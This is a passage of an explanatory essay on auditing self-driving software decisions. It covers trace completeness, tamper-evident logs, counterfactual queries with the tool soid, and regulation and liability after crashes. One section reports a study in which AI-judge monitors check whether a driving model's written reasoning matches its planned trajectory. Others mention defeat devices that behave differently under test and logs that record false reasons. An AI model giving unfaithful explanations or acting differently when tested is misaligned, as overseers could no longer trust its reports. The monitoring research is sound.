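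These scores depend heavily on the failure rates that Temel chose. The paper reports that 23 of the 500 decisions were not fully reconstructable, close to the 22 or so expected from those two rates. But 23 failures in 500 would give a score of 95.4%, not 98.1%. The higher figure presumably gives partial credit for incomplete records, although the definition allows none. The paper's much lower scores for other explanation methods are estimates, not measurements.

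In one recorded decision, the robot stopped for a worker 1.5 metres away and logged a collision risk of 0.70 as the reason. It also logged that it would have slowed down instead if the worker had been at least 2 metres away. An auditor can test that statement by placing the worker at 2.1 metres and running the software again.

TRACE's measures check only whether such statements exist, not whether they are true. If our car's software had linked its first slowdown to a camera image showing the pedestrian, the decision could get full marks even though she had no effect on it.

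A trace can also become less complete over time. To save storage, Temel suggests keeping full details of every decision for 24 hours, and after that only of flagged decisions. If the software failed to detect a pedestrian but no harm resulted, nothing would prompt it to flag the decision, and the evidence would be deleted after 24 hours.

The engineering association IEEE measures transparency in levels instead of percentages. Its standard IEEE 7001-2021 covers all kinds of autonomous systems and sets five levels for each group of people with an interest in the system (IEEE, 2022, *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy*). *IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes the draft standard's levels for accident investigators, as they apply to robots. Each level includes the ones below it.

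| Level | What investigators must receive |
|---|---|
| 1 | A recording of the situation around the robot, which they can play back |
| 2 | A time-stamped log of sensor inputs, user commands and outputs to the motors |
| 3 | A log in an open or industry-standard format that also includes high-level decisions |
| 4 | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Tools from the designers for visualising the log |

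In our crosswalk example, a level 3 log would contain the decision to slow down, and a level 4 log would add the hidden-area rule. The UN recorder apparently does not have to store reasons, so it probably would not reach level 4.

A system complies with the draft if it reaches level 1 for just one group, so Winfield and colleagues warn that a bare claim of compliance would be misleading. They expect systems that can endanger people to need higher levels than others. In one of their examples, a vacuum-cleaning robot for hospitals needs only level 3 because it has few behaviours and does not learn. Neither is true of a car with a learned planner.

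The draft counts only honest information as transparent, so a false reason should not qualify for level 4. But the assessor tests whether the required feature is present, and Winfield and colleagues describe no method for checking whether a logged reason is true. They also report that it is unresolved whether a neural network counts as transparent if people can inspect every part of it and still not understand its behaviour.

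### Has anyone altered it?

People with authorised access to a device may change its logs to escape blame, as *Accountability of Things* (2023) points out. The usual protection relies on a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short string called a digest. If even one character of the data changes, so does the digest. *PDRIMA* (2025), a design for monitoring software on secure processors, uses a log in which each entry carries its own digest and that of the entry before it. In its simplest form, such a chain works like this:

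*dₙ* = *H*(*eₙ*, *dₙ₋₁*)

Here *eₙ* is the new entry, *dₙ₋₁* is the previous digest and *H* is the hash function.

Suppose someone at the company changes the time of the first detection from 3.1 to 2.7 seconds, so that the software seems to have detected the pedestrian almost as soon as she stepped off the kerb. The digest of that entry no longer matches the one stored in the next entry. To hide the change, the person would have to recalculate all the later digests, which a computer can do in moments. The chain therefore offers little protection against tampering by the company unless an outsider already holds a later digest.

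Researchers have proposed several ways to store that evidence elsewhere. *Data Authorisation and Validation in Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) describes a scheme in which a car uploads its crash data to a cloud server and sends proof of the upload to nearby vehicles. In *A Distributed 'Black Box' Audit Trail Design Specification* (2020), Falco and Siegel use a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single party controls. Their design also covers software updates, since even a trusted person can install an incompatible version by mistake.

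A Merkle tree lets an auditor verify one entry without seeing the rest of the log. It combines digests in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until one digest is left. In a log with a million entries, about 20 digests are enough to confirm that an entry belongs to the log. *Accountability of Things* organises such a tree by time, so an auditor can narrow tampering down to a particular second.

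*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a paper on software agents, criticises a common arrangement in which a service's operator vouches for its own logs. This arrangement fails when the operator is a party to the dispute, as a car manufacturer usually is after a crash.

*Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) makes the same point by comparing two aviation records. A crew writes its own logbook, but another company builds and seals the flight recorder, and independent investigators control how it is opened. The paper proposes giving software logs some of that independence. A secure chip that the operator did not design would measure the software that writes the log, and an outsider would check the measurement.

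The chip can confirm that the right program wrote the log, but not that the log is accurate. If the program labels every slowdown near a person "slowing for pedestrian", the false label at our crosswalk will still have valid proof of origin. Hash chains can't confirm that a log is accurate either, and they can't reveal an event that the software never logged.

*The Role of Vehicles in Digital Forensic Investigations* (2026) recommends that investigators look for independent corroboration of a vehicle's data and check whether the data are physically plausible. A shop's security camera might show when the pedestrian stepped off the kerb. If the log recorded the car braking from 7 metres a second to a standstill in 0.3 seconds, the auditor would know that it was wrong, because ordinary tyres cannot slow a car at 23 m/s².

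### Would the car have braked if ...?

An auditor who has a trustworthy log can then examine the software. *'Put the Car on the Stand'* (Judson, Elacqua and colleagues, 2023) presents soid, a tool for querying a program about its decisions. The simplest query, called a factual query, checks whether the program makes the logged decision when given the logged inputs. If it does not, the auditor has to find out whether the log, the program or the rerun is at fault before continuing.

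An auditor can also use soid to check what would have happened in other circumstances. A single proof can cover a range of inputs, whereas an ordinary counterfactual test gives one answer per run.

In the paper's main example, a simulated self-driving car enters an intersection without the right of way because another car is signalling a right turn. The other car goes straight on and they collide. An investigator wants to know whether the self-driving car might have stayed where it was if the signal had been different. The query has five steps:

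1. Soid turns the logged inputs into equations. For example, the other car's position is 1.376 and its signal is "right".
2. The investigator frees one value. The signal may now be anything except "right", while the other equations stay the same.
3. The investigator specifies the behaviour to look for, in this case that the car does not move.
4. Soid runs the car's program with a symbol in place of the signal. Wherever the program could branch, soid follows each possible branch and records the condition for taking it. In this example it finds three paths.
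5. A solver, which is a program that determines whether any values satisfy a set of conditions, searches for a signal that would keep the car where it was. If there is one, the investigator receives it as an example. If there is none, the solver has proved that no other signal would have made a difference.

The solver checks whether the car *would* have moved in every case by searching for one in which it would not have. If none exists, the answer is yes.

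Judson and colleagues asked such questions about three cars. All three ran the same code and drove into the intersection, but their decision models had learned from different rewards.

| Car | What its training rewarded | Might it have waited if the signal had been different? | And if the other car's position could also differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Speed, with a heavy penalty for crashes | Yes | Yes |
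| Impatient | Speed only | No | No |
| Pathological | Mainly crashes | No | Yes |

The answers distinguish the three cars, even though all three did the same thing in the actual crash. A verbal explanation might not have distinguished them. Judson and colleagues point out that the same explanation would fit both the standard and the pathological car: going straight was unlikely to cause a crash and would bring the car closer to its goal.

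The queries about the signal took about 8 seconds each. Letting the position vary between 1.0 and 1.5 as well increased the number of paths to 19 and the time to 2–5 minutes. Testing sample positions one by one might be faster, but it could miss the few where a car behaves differently.

Soid analyses the whole program, not just the trained model inside it. In another example, a program estimated health risks from height and weight. The model was correct, but the program gave it pounds and inches as if they were kilograms and metres. An auditor who examined only the model would have found nothing wrong. In a driving system, one module could similarly send speeds in miles per hour to another that expected kilometres per hour.

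Soid needs the program's code and works only if the program always produces the same output from the same inputs. The 2023 version does not support deep neural networks. It also examines a single decision with the surroundings held still, so it cannot show how the pedestrian or the scooter rider would have reacted.

That makes soid suitable for an explicit planner. At our crosswalk, an auditor might use it to prove that the planner would have stopped for a detected pedestrian at any speed up to 40 km/h. The auditor could not use soid to check whether the detector would have listed her if she had worn a lighter coat, because the detector is a deep network. For the same reason, soid cannot yet analyze most learned planners or VLA models.

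Judson and colleagues write that a car, unlike a human witness, cannot lie, though they acknowledge that the program and log the investigator receives must match what was in the car. They also acknowledge that a manufacturer could install a "defeat device", software that behaves differently under test. An auditor can guard against a switched program by comparing the digest of the program received with the one the car logged on the day of the incident.

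### Does the stated reason match the action?

When a VLA model writes out its reasoning, an auditor can check the text against both the road and the trajectory. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) applied this check to 150 outputs that Nvidia's Alpamayo 1.5 produced while driving in a simulator built from recordings of real roads. The results are published as the DriveAlignBench dataset.

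They first checked the text without looking at the trajectory. They called a text reliable if the camera images supported its facts, the manoeuvre was safe and the reason justified the manoeuvre. Of the 150 texts, 50 failed. In 43 of these, the images did not support what the model wrote. For example, it described a vehicle as directly ahead when the vehicle was in the next lane.

The text's reliability depended on the manoeuvre. It was reliable in 61 of 75 cases of lane keeping but in only 16 of 42 lane changes. For yielding, which our crosswalk requires, it was reliable in 3 of 8 cases, but eight cases are too few to give a dependable rate.

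The researchers then compared the 100 reliable texts with their trajectories. In 26 cases the trajectory contradicted the text, differed from it substantially or left out the manoeuvre. That left 74 of the original 150 outputs, just under half, with a reliable text and a matching trajectory.

The researchers also tested whether software could detect the 26 mismatches. The simplest monitor translated the text and the trajectory into fixed labels and compared the labels. Another gave the text and a list of the car's planned positions to an AI model, which acted as the judge. The most advanced, the lane-aware monitor, also gave the judge the distance the car would be from the centre of its lane.

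Checking a trajectory against its written description can depend on measuring the car's movement relative to the lane. In one example, Alpamayo's output described nudging left around a rubbish bin, but the trajectory ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading because the lane curved right. Relative to the centre of the lane, the car moved from 0.96 metres on the right to 0.54 metres on the left, as described.

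| Monitor | Judge | Mismatches detected (of 26) | False alarms (of 74) | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed labels | None | 9 | 13 | 0.38 |
| Positions only | Qwen3.5-4B | 22 | 28 | 0.58 |
| Positions only | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 19 | 16 | 0.62 |
| Positions only | Claude Opus 5.5 | 18 | 15 | 0.61 |
| Positions only | Jev 1.14 | 21 | 28 | 0.56 |
| Lane-aware | Qwen3.5-4B | 23 | 16 | 0.71 |
| Lane-aware | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 21 | 7 | 0.78 |
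| Lane-aware | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21 | 4 | 0.82 |
| Lane-aware | Jev 1.14 | 23 | 22 | 0.65 |

The F1 score combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of mismatches that the monitor detects. With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, 21 of the lane-aware monitor's 25 alarms were correct, and it detected 21 of 26 mismatches, giving an F1 score of 0.82. Lane information made more difference than the choice of judge. Even the small Qwen model did better with lane information than Opus did without it.

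Some of the remaining errors came from reading the text too literally. Qwen rejected the word "stop" because the car was still creeping forward at a few centimetres a second. An auditor who relies on such a judge has to check a sample of its verdicts by hand.

### Do mismatches reveal danger?

Yu and colleagues also judged whether each trajectory would be safe to drive. Among the 100 outputs with reliable text, 7 of the 26 mismatched trajectories were unsafe (27%), compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones (3%), so a mismatch is a warning sign that the trajectory may be unsafe.

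A monitor that raised an alarm for every mismatch between text and trajectory, and for nothing else, would catch 7 of the 9 unsafe plans. It would miss the other 2 because their text and trajectory agree. It would also raise 19 alarms on safe plans, so only about one alarm in four would be for an unsafe plan. The lane-aware monitor with Opus came very close to this, catching the same 7 unsafe plans and raising 18 alarms on safe ones. Detecting mismatches better would hardly improve it as a safety monitor.

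Nine unsafe plans are a small sample, so the researchers collected another 15 from hazardous scenes. The text and trajectory disagreed in 10 of these 15. Even a monitor that caught every mismatch would therefore have missed the other five.

False alarms would be a bigger problem on ordinary roads, where unsafe plans are rarer than in this deliberately varied dataset. A planner that runs ten times a second produces a million plans in about 28 hours. If 100 of them were unsafe and mismatches were as common as in the dataset, a perfect monitor would catch about 78 unsafe plans and raise about 209,000 alarms on safe ones, too many for a car to brake at every alarm.

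With Qwen as the judge, requiring two alarms in a row raised the share of alarms that were correct from 58% to 88% but lowered the share of mismatches detected from 88% to 60%.

Speed also matters if the monitor acts during a drive. The planner produces a new trajectory every 100 milliseconds, while the lane-aware monitor took 30.5 seconds per plan with Qwen and 3.75 seconds with DeepSeek. Jev, which chooses between set answers instead of writing text, took about 100 milliseconds but raised many more false alarms than DeepSeek. An auditor working from recordings can use the slower, more accurate judges to select plans for people to review.

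The scores don't reflect how uncertain the labels are. One person labelled most of the 150 outputs, and a second independently labelled only 10 of them. They agreed on nearly all of those 10, but they agreed about the reliability of the text for only 13 of the 19 candidates for the set of hazardous scenes.

An explanation can pass both of Yu's checks and still be unfaithful, as with Foutter's consistency conditions. An auditor would also need to test whether the explanation influenced the trajectory, for example by editing its text and checking whether the trajectory changes.

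### Was the decision acceptable?

An auditor needs a standard to judge a decision against, and a trace alone doesn't provide one. Kusano, Beatty and colleagues at Waymo use a model, fitted to human driving data, of an unimpaired driver who is watching the danger. They compare this model's responses with those of Waymo's system in simulated conflicts that other road users start.

At our crosswalk, the result would depend on when the comparison begins. The pedestrian stepped off the kerb at 2.6 seconds and the car braked hard at 3.2, a delay of 0.6 seconds. If the model driver took one second to react to her stepping off, they would have braked 0.4 seconds later than the car did and travelled another 2.8 metres in that time. The car stopped just short of her, so the model driver, braking equally hard from the same speed, would have hit her.

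An attentive human driver might have noticed the pedestrian beside the van before she moved, and might already have slowed to walking pace. A comparison between the car and a human driver that starts when she steps off the kerb leaves out the car's main mistake, which was failing to detect her earlier. The auditor should therefore state when the comparison starts and who chose that moment.

### Who should audit, and with what access?

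The developer's engineers know the software best and can run every check described here, but they also have an interest in the result. A fatal 2019 crash in Florida shows how this can affect access to evidence. It involved a Tesla on Autopilot, a system that automates only part of the driving. According to Thadani and Siddiqui's *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, the company told the survivor and the victim's family that it did not have the crucial data. A hacker working for the plaintiffs then found the data on a chip from the car. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its own servers all along.

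PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* explains that Tesla's cars at the time normally uploaded their crash data to the company and then marked the copy in the car for deletion. A hash chain alone would not have helped the plaintiffs, because the file was missing, not altered. A receipt for the upload, held by someone outside Tesla, would have shown that the file existed.

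An outside auditor needs different access for each question:

| Question | What the auditor needs |
|---|---|
| Is the record complete and unaltered? | The full log, and digests held outside the company |
| Does it reproduce the decision? | The software, model weights and map from that day, and a computer that can run them |
| Does the stated reason match the action? | The written reason, trajectory, camera images and lane map, plus the means to change inputs and rerun the planner |
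| Was the decision acceptable? | The results of the other checks, and a standard that the company did not choose alone |

Temel argues that TRACE's logs would let outside reviewers check decisions against safety requirements without seeing a company's model weights or training data. The logs are enough for comparing a recorded decision with a rule, but reviewers must be able to run the model to find out whether the logged reason caused the action.

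An investigator who uses the tool soid does not have to read the program's code, because soid handles it. The investigator only needs to know what the program's inputs and outputs mean. A company could therefore install its software on a computer that an independent laboratory controls, and the laboratory could answer the investigator's questions without publishing the code.

The developer's own tools are harder to avoid, because raw logs are difficult to read. For this reason, the draft of IEEE 7001 reserves its highest level for designers who give investigators tools to visualise the logs. But such a tool can repeat the software's mistakes. If it uses a label like Autoware's "crosswalk", it will display a slowdown for a hidden area the same way as a slowdown for a person.

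Auditors can test the tool before they rely on it. They could delete the pedestrian from a log's object list and see whether the display still shows her as the reason for slowing. They could also read part of the raw file with their own program and compare the results. This is easier if the log uses an open format.

An independent audit can review a company's procedures without checking individual decisions. A company that follows good procedures can still give the wrong reason why a car made a particular stop. Waymo (2025) announced that TÜV SÜD, a testing and certification company, had spent several months auditing the programme that provides remote assistance to its cars and the one that produces its safety case, the structured argument that the cars are safe enough. According to Waymo, the audit compared these programmes with industry standards and best practices.

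Auditors should pick some uneventful drives at random and compare the camera images with the software's list of detected objects. If the company selects the drives, or the auditors look only at collisions and alarms, the sample will leave out dangers that the software missed.

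## What must manufacturers explain to regulators, courts and the public?

Outside auditors can pick drives at random only if the manufacturer agrees or the law gives them that power. Most of the law on automated driving instead requires manufacturers to argue beforehand that the whole system is safe enough, and to report certain events afterwards. They usually have to explain a single decision only after something has gone wrong.

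### Approval under the UN rules

UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 contain the same safety requirements but belong to different treaties, as The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) explains. Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement with 62 parties, and manufacturers can sell a vehicle approved in one of these countries in the others without further checks. The Global Technical Regulation falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, China and Canada but does not provide for mutual recognition of approvals. The secretary of the UN working group behind the rules expects them to take effect in January 2027.

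Earlier vehicle rules mostly set a test and a pass mark. The new ones rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and in-service reporting, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

The safety management system is the set of procedures a company uses to keep its vehicles safe, both during development and once they are on the road. It would specify, for example, who may approve a software update and what happens when a test driver reports a fault. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's account of the draft, describes regular internal and independent audits of these procedures.

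A manufacturer's safety case is its argument that the vehicle is safe enough. It might include the claim that the car avoids people who step out from behind parked vehicles, because the detector usually finds them in time and the hidden-area rule slows the car when the detector cannot. The evidence would come from track tests, public roads and simulation. Sidley notes that authorities can ask for demonstrations or further tests, and that the manufacturer has to show that its simulations are credible.

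A safety case can be sound even if nobody can explain some of the failures included in it. Suppose the detector lists the pedestrian in time in 9,990 of 10,000 simulated approaches, and the hidden-area rule prevents a collision in nine of the other ten. The manufacturer can argue that a one in 10,000 risk of collision is acceptable under such difficult conditions, even if it never finds out why the detector failed ten times.

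In-service reporting begins once the vehicles are on the road. Consumer Reports describes three types of reporting in the draft: prompt notice of critical occurrences, short-term reports on significant events, and periodic reports on wider trends. The manufacturer must also investigate safety-relevant occurrences and use what it learns.

Sidley, GlobalAutoRegs and the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, describe no provision that requires a system to be able to explain an individual driving decision. The closest requirements are the duty to investigate and the rule that the recorder's data must come with information from the manufacturer on how to interpret them.

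One performance requirement does depend on a causal explanation. Sidley quotes the draft as saying that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". In our example, the scooter rider ran into the car from behind, so someone has to decide whether the car's late, hard braking was a cause. In May 2026, SAE, an engineering body that publishes many vehicle standards, proposed clarifying what this requirement means during approval. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal calls for a root cause analysis and an explanation of any collision involving the ADS in the manufacturer's road tests or in tests to confirm its results. If the ADS contributed, the manufacturer would also have to show how it dealt with the causes.

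The evidence a manufacturer needs depends on how far back a root cause has to go. A log is enough to establish that the car stopped hard because the detector listed the pedestrian late, but only experiments on the network can establish that the detection was late because the training data contained too few dark coats. A report that gives only the first cause may satisfy an official without showing engineers how to fix the problem.

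A May 2026 proposal for the official guidance, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would have manufacturers analyse every occurrence after deployment, but it accepts that some analyses will not identify any corrective action. That seems reasonable when a stationary car is hit from behind, but it would also let a company record an unexplained detection as a known residual risk.

Mutual recognition makes the first authority's review more important. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Switzerland asked whether the rules on the competence of approval authorities also apply to countries that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere, and the British representative answered that they apply only to the authority that grants the approval. If that authority accepts a weak argument about hidden pedestrians, the car can be sold in dozens of countries whose officials never examined the argument.

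End-to-end systems may eventually face stricter demands. Japan has collected comments from governments and industry on what these systems need from the rules, and GlobalAutoRegs' summary lists explainability and root cause analysis as the first of five topics. In October 2026, Japan proposed an approach whose second step includes discussing possible requirements specific to these systems. *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026), from the international motoring federation FIA, calls the June rules the beginning of an evolving framework and not a definitive validation of the technology.

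### The EU tests behaviour

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets the European Union's approval rules for fully automated vehicles. According to one of its recitals, in the version on EUR-Lex, tests alone are not enough because these systems are complex. Manufacturers must therefore also provide documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk to occupants and other road users.

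Eriksson argues that European regulators responded to opacity in ways that don't require them to understand a system's internal workings. They limit the conditions in which a system may drive, such as certain roads or weather. They test the whole vehicle's behaviour in defined scenarios instead of examining how particular components work. They also rely increasingly on road tests and on monitoring after the sale, which makes it hard to say where testing ends and deployment begins and, on Eriksson's account, makes the public subjects in an endless experiment.

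A car can pass a scenario test without having learned to anticipate hidden pedestrians. In the crosswalk example, a dummy steps out from behind a van, and the car passes if it stops in time. A planner that has only learned to slow down beside vans would also pass, because the test doesn't include other things that could hide a pedestrian, such as a hedge.

Testers can run the same scenario on an explicit planner and an end-to-end network without having to believe the manufacturer's account of either. They can add a scenario in which an object hides a person, but they cannot test every object that might do so. Knowing what the planner responds to would help them choose the next scenario, so they have a practical reason to want some access to its mechanism.

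Eriksson concludes that the approval process never resolves the uncertainties and leaves them to continual adjustment afterwards. Similarly, a human driving test samples behaviour and relies on experience and policing for the rest. But a driving licence covers only one person, whereas a single approval can allow thousands of cars onto the road with the same undiscovered fault.

### Reporting in the United States and Britain

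American manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and no federal authority approves the design first. NHTSA therefore mostly acts after cars are on the road, by investigating suspected defects and seeking recalls. In October 2025, for example, it opened an investigation into Waymo cars that had driven past stopped school buses, and Waymo recalled its software that December. Such an investigation can require a company to explain a particular behaviour in detail, but it normally starts with a pattern of incidents or a single serious one.

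The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration learns of many incidents through its Standing General Order of 2021, which requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving and driver assistance. An amendment in June 2025 gave companies five days to report the most serious crashes. Consumer Reports wants the reports to add whether the car was outside its intended operating conditions, whether a relevant system had failed and whether the car had asked a person to take over. It also wants companies to report the number of miles driven, which is needed to calculate crash rates.

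The United States voted for the Global Technical Regulation, but the vote does not change American law. Under the 1998 agreement, each country decides through its own process what to adopt, and Sidley says the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations. One obstacle is that federal vehicle standards must be specific and objective, and a safety case is neither in the usual sense. Consumer Reports warns that without independent evaluation, a safety case could let the manufacturer alone decide that its vehicle is safe enough.

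The SELF DRIVE Act, which Representative Bob Latta introduced in February 2026, would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles and aims to replace differing state rules with a federal framework. Consumer Reports opposes any federal rule that stops states and cities from collecting safety data. NHTSA is also revising its guidance, which would remain voluntary. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the agency opened a year-long consultation on 31 July 2026 and that the new guidance may include chapters on safety cases, remote assistance and data recording.

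Britain has put its rules into one statute, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024. It requires automated vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, much like the UN benchmark. A company called the authorised self-driving entity is responsible for how the vehicle drives, and it commits a crime if it gives the government false or misleading safety information or withholds required information. Government inspectors can investigate incidents to reduce future risk, without assigning blame. This model comes from air accident investigation, where people tend to speak more openly if the investigator will not sue them.

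The Act depends on detailed regulations. The government planned to allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026, under a separate permit scheme, and to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

British law also makes explanation less important for compensation. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer pays the injured person and can then try to recover the money from whoever was responsible. The victim has to show that the car caused the accident but does not have to find a defect in the software. Any dispute about the software is then between the insurer and the manufacturer, who can both afford experts.

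### What a court can demand

European Union Directive 2024/2853 sets new liability rules for defective products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software as a product. An injured person still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but the directive makes each of these easier to prove when the company holds the evidence.

Suppose the scooter rider in our example is injured and sues the manufacturer. The rider must first present enough facts to make the claim plausible, perhaps a shop's video of a sudden stop and witnesses' accounts. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must protect trade secrets, for example by restricting who may see a file.

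A court can also require the company to present the evidence in a form that is easy to access and understand, if the cost is proportionate. This is probably the closest European law comes to a duty to explain a driving decision. According to the directive's recitals, a company may have to create a new document by compiling evidence it already holds. It is less clear whether the company would have to rerun archived software on an altered scene, such as one in which the pedestrian wears a lighter coat, because the results would be new evidence.

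In certain situations the court presumes what the rider would otherwise have to prove.

| Situation | What the court presumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | A defect | It withholds the detector's log |
| The product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | A defect | The car does not meet a legal requirement on detecting pedestrians |
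| An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A defect | The car brakes violently on an empty road |
| The product is defective, and the damage is typical of that defect | A causal link | A car that brakes without reason is hit from behind |
| Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, but a defect or causal link is likely | A defect, a causal link or both | Nobody can explain the score of 0.31, but tests show that the detector often misses dark coats |

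The last row matters most for learned systems. Under the recitals, a person suing over an AI system does not have to explain the system's characteristics to show that proof is excessively difficult. They must still show that a defect is likely. Once they have, the manufacturer needs an explanation to rebut the presumption.

A good trace can help the manufacturer do this. In our case it could show that the rider was following at less than half the safe distance, which may reduce or eliminate the compensation. It would also show that the software detected the pedestrian late, so a company cannot rely on the helpful parts of its log and withhold the rest.

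Under the directive, a court can order a defendant to disclose only evidence it has, so a company that never logged rejected detections has no score of 0.31 to hand over. The other presumptions may still help the rider, but the directive does not tell manufacturers what to log. The recording rules do, and they apparently leave out the options a planner rejected.

Cars that reached the market earlier remain subject to the 1985 directive, which contains none of these presumptions. So for some years, European courts could apply different rules of proof to two robotaxis of the same model.

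### Does anyone have a right to an explanation?

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask for meaningful information about the logic of a decision that a computer alone made about them, if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree.

In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on what a company must explain about an automated decision, in the case of an Austrian woman who had been refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. The company has to explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to her data, and a complicated formula is not enough. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. In the terms used for driving software, the court required a faithful explanation and suggested a counterfactual one.

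This probably does not apply to the pedestrian at our crosswalk. The planner chooses a speed for the car and does not evaluate her as an individual, so a manufacturer could argue that it made no decision about her in the legal sense, even though a decision not to brake could affect her far more than a refused phone contract. It could also argue that it cannot identify her, although the car's cameras record her. She would be more likely to obtain the recording of herself than an explanation of why the planner did not respond to her presence. The passenger has an even weaker claim, since the braking decision did not use the passenger's personal data.

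Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people the right to a clear explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in certain decisions about them. The right covers only listed uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring. The list also includes systems for managing road traffic, but Article 86 excludes them.

Vehicles also fall outside the right because the AI Act leaves most of its requirements for them to vehicle legislation. It only requires the Commission to take the Act's standards on matters such as record-keeping and transparency into account when writing future vehicle rules. Those rules could introduce a duty to explain driving decisions into European law, but manufacturers would probably owe it to approval authorities, not passengers.

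### When the company knows and does not tell

On 2 October 2023, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman underneath and dragged her about six metres.

Within weeks Cruise had an explanation of the second movement. Its software had wrongly classified the impact as a collision with the side of the car, and it was designed to move out of traffic after such a collision instead of staying where it was. This is a good trace of a decision because it includes both the wrong intermediate result and the rule that acted on it. The explanation led to a recall of 950 cars.

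Cruise did not tell officials plainly that its car had dragged a woman. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired, found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Staff planned to show a video in those meetings instead of describing what happened, but poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing all of it. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left out the dragging. California suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and in a separate criminal case it admitted submitting a false report and agreed to pay $500,000.

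Cruise's account was largely true but incomplete. A human driver had hit the woman first, and officials who heard only that would have understood why she was in front of the car but would not have known to ask about a second decision. Better methods for interpreting neural networks would not have changed that.

Tesla's case concerns what the public can see. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two Model 3 cars that stopped in live lanes of American freeways in October 2025. In Florida, a lorry clipped the car and pushed it into another lorry. In Arizona, a pickup truck hit the car from behind. Both Tesla drivers died, and Tesla confirmed in its reports to the regulator that a driver assistance system was engaged in both cars.

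Legally, neither car was driving itself. Under rules such as UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which covers driver assistance, the person at the wheel remains responsible. People can still ask why the car stopped, as they would with a robotaxi, but the answer is not in the published reports. Tesla had the account of each crash, the software version and the field on operating conditions blacked out as confidential business information.

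A car can stop in a live lane because it detected an obstacle that was not there, because the driver failed to respond to warnings, or because a part broke. A short account of the crash might show which of these happened. Two similar crashes within four weeks might share a fault, but outsiders have no good way to check without knowing which software version each car was running. To connect the reports to the two deaths, journalists at Electrek had to match them against other accounts of the crashes.

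NHTSA can see the information Tesla redacted, so it can still investigate, but outsiders cannot check whether it should have opened an investigation. According to Popa, the Dutch authority that approved Tesla's supervised driving system in April 2026 sealed its safety review at the company's request.

Companies have some legitimate secrets, and a detailed description of operating conditions could help a competitor. A version number, or two sentences about a car standing still on a freeway, seems much less likely to do so. In a January 2026 Consumer Reports survey, 89% of Americans said that companies should have to report collisions and other dangerous incidents to regulators. The question did not cover who else should be able to read the reports.

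### Are crash rates enough?

Some people think explaining each decision is the wrong goal, because the public cares about how often cars hurt people, and that can be counted without understanding a neural network. In 2025 Waymo's researchers reported that over 56.7 million miles its cars had about 85% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of roads. If that is right, delaying such cars until someone can explain each decision would lead to more deaths.

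Another part of the argument is that human drivers aren't transparent either. In an experiment that Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described in 1977, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. When asked why, they talked about quality, and none of them mentioned the position. We license human drivers even though one who says "I braked because I saw her" may be making up a reason in the same way.

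The best reply accepts the point about people but denies that it settles what we should ask of machines. An engineer can rerun a planner with the pedestrian removed to see whether its decision changes, if someone kept the inputs and the software. It would be odd to give up such an easy and useful test because we can't run it on a human driver.

Crash rates have trouble with rare events as well. American roads see about 1.2 deaths for every 100 million miles. If a fleet were exactly as dangerous as that, the chance of no deaths in *n* hundred million miles would be

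*P* = *e*^(−1.2*n*)

For 200 million miles, roughly what Waymo has driven, this is *e*^(−2.4), or about 9%. Even a perfect record over that distance would not meet the usual 5% standard, which requires about 250 million miles. The miles also come from many software versions, so the oldest miles are weak evidence about the current one.

Supporters of statistics sensibly propose counting more than deaths. Serious injuries are far more common, and near misses are more common still. In October 2026, the European Commission presented a test of such measures using recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883 at distinguishing crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. A regulator could monitor measures like these and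 act before anyone died.

They work only for dangers that somebody measures, and a car cannot log a near miss with a person it never detected. Overall results can also improve while one group of people does worse. Suppose a fleet cuts serious injuries in a city from 100 a year to 40, but injuries to people in dark clothing at night rise from 5 to 10. Nobody would notice that rise unless someone had recorded what the injured people were wearing. An engineer who knew that the detector gives dark coats low scores would have known to record clothing.

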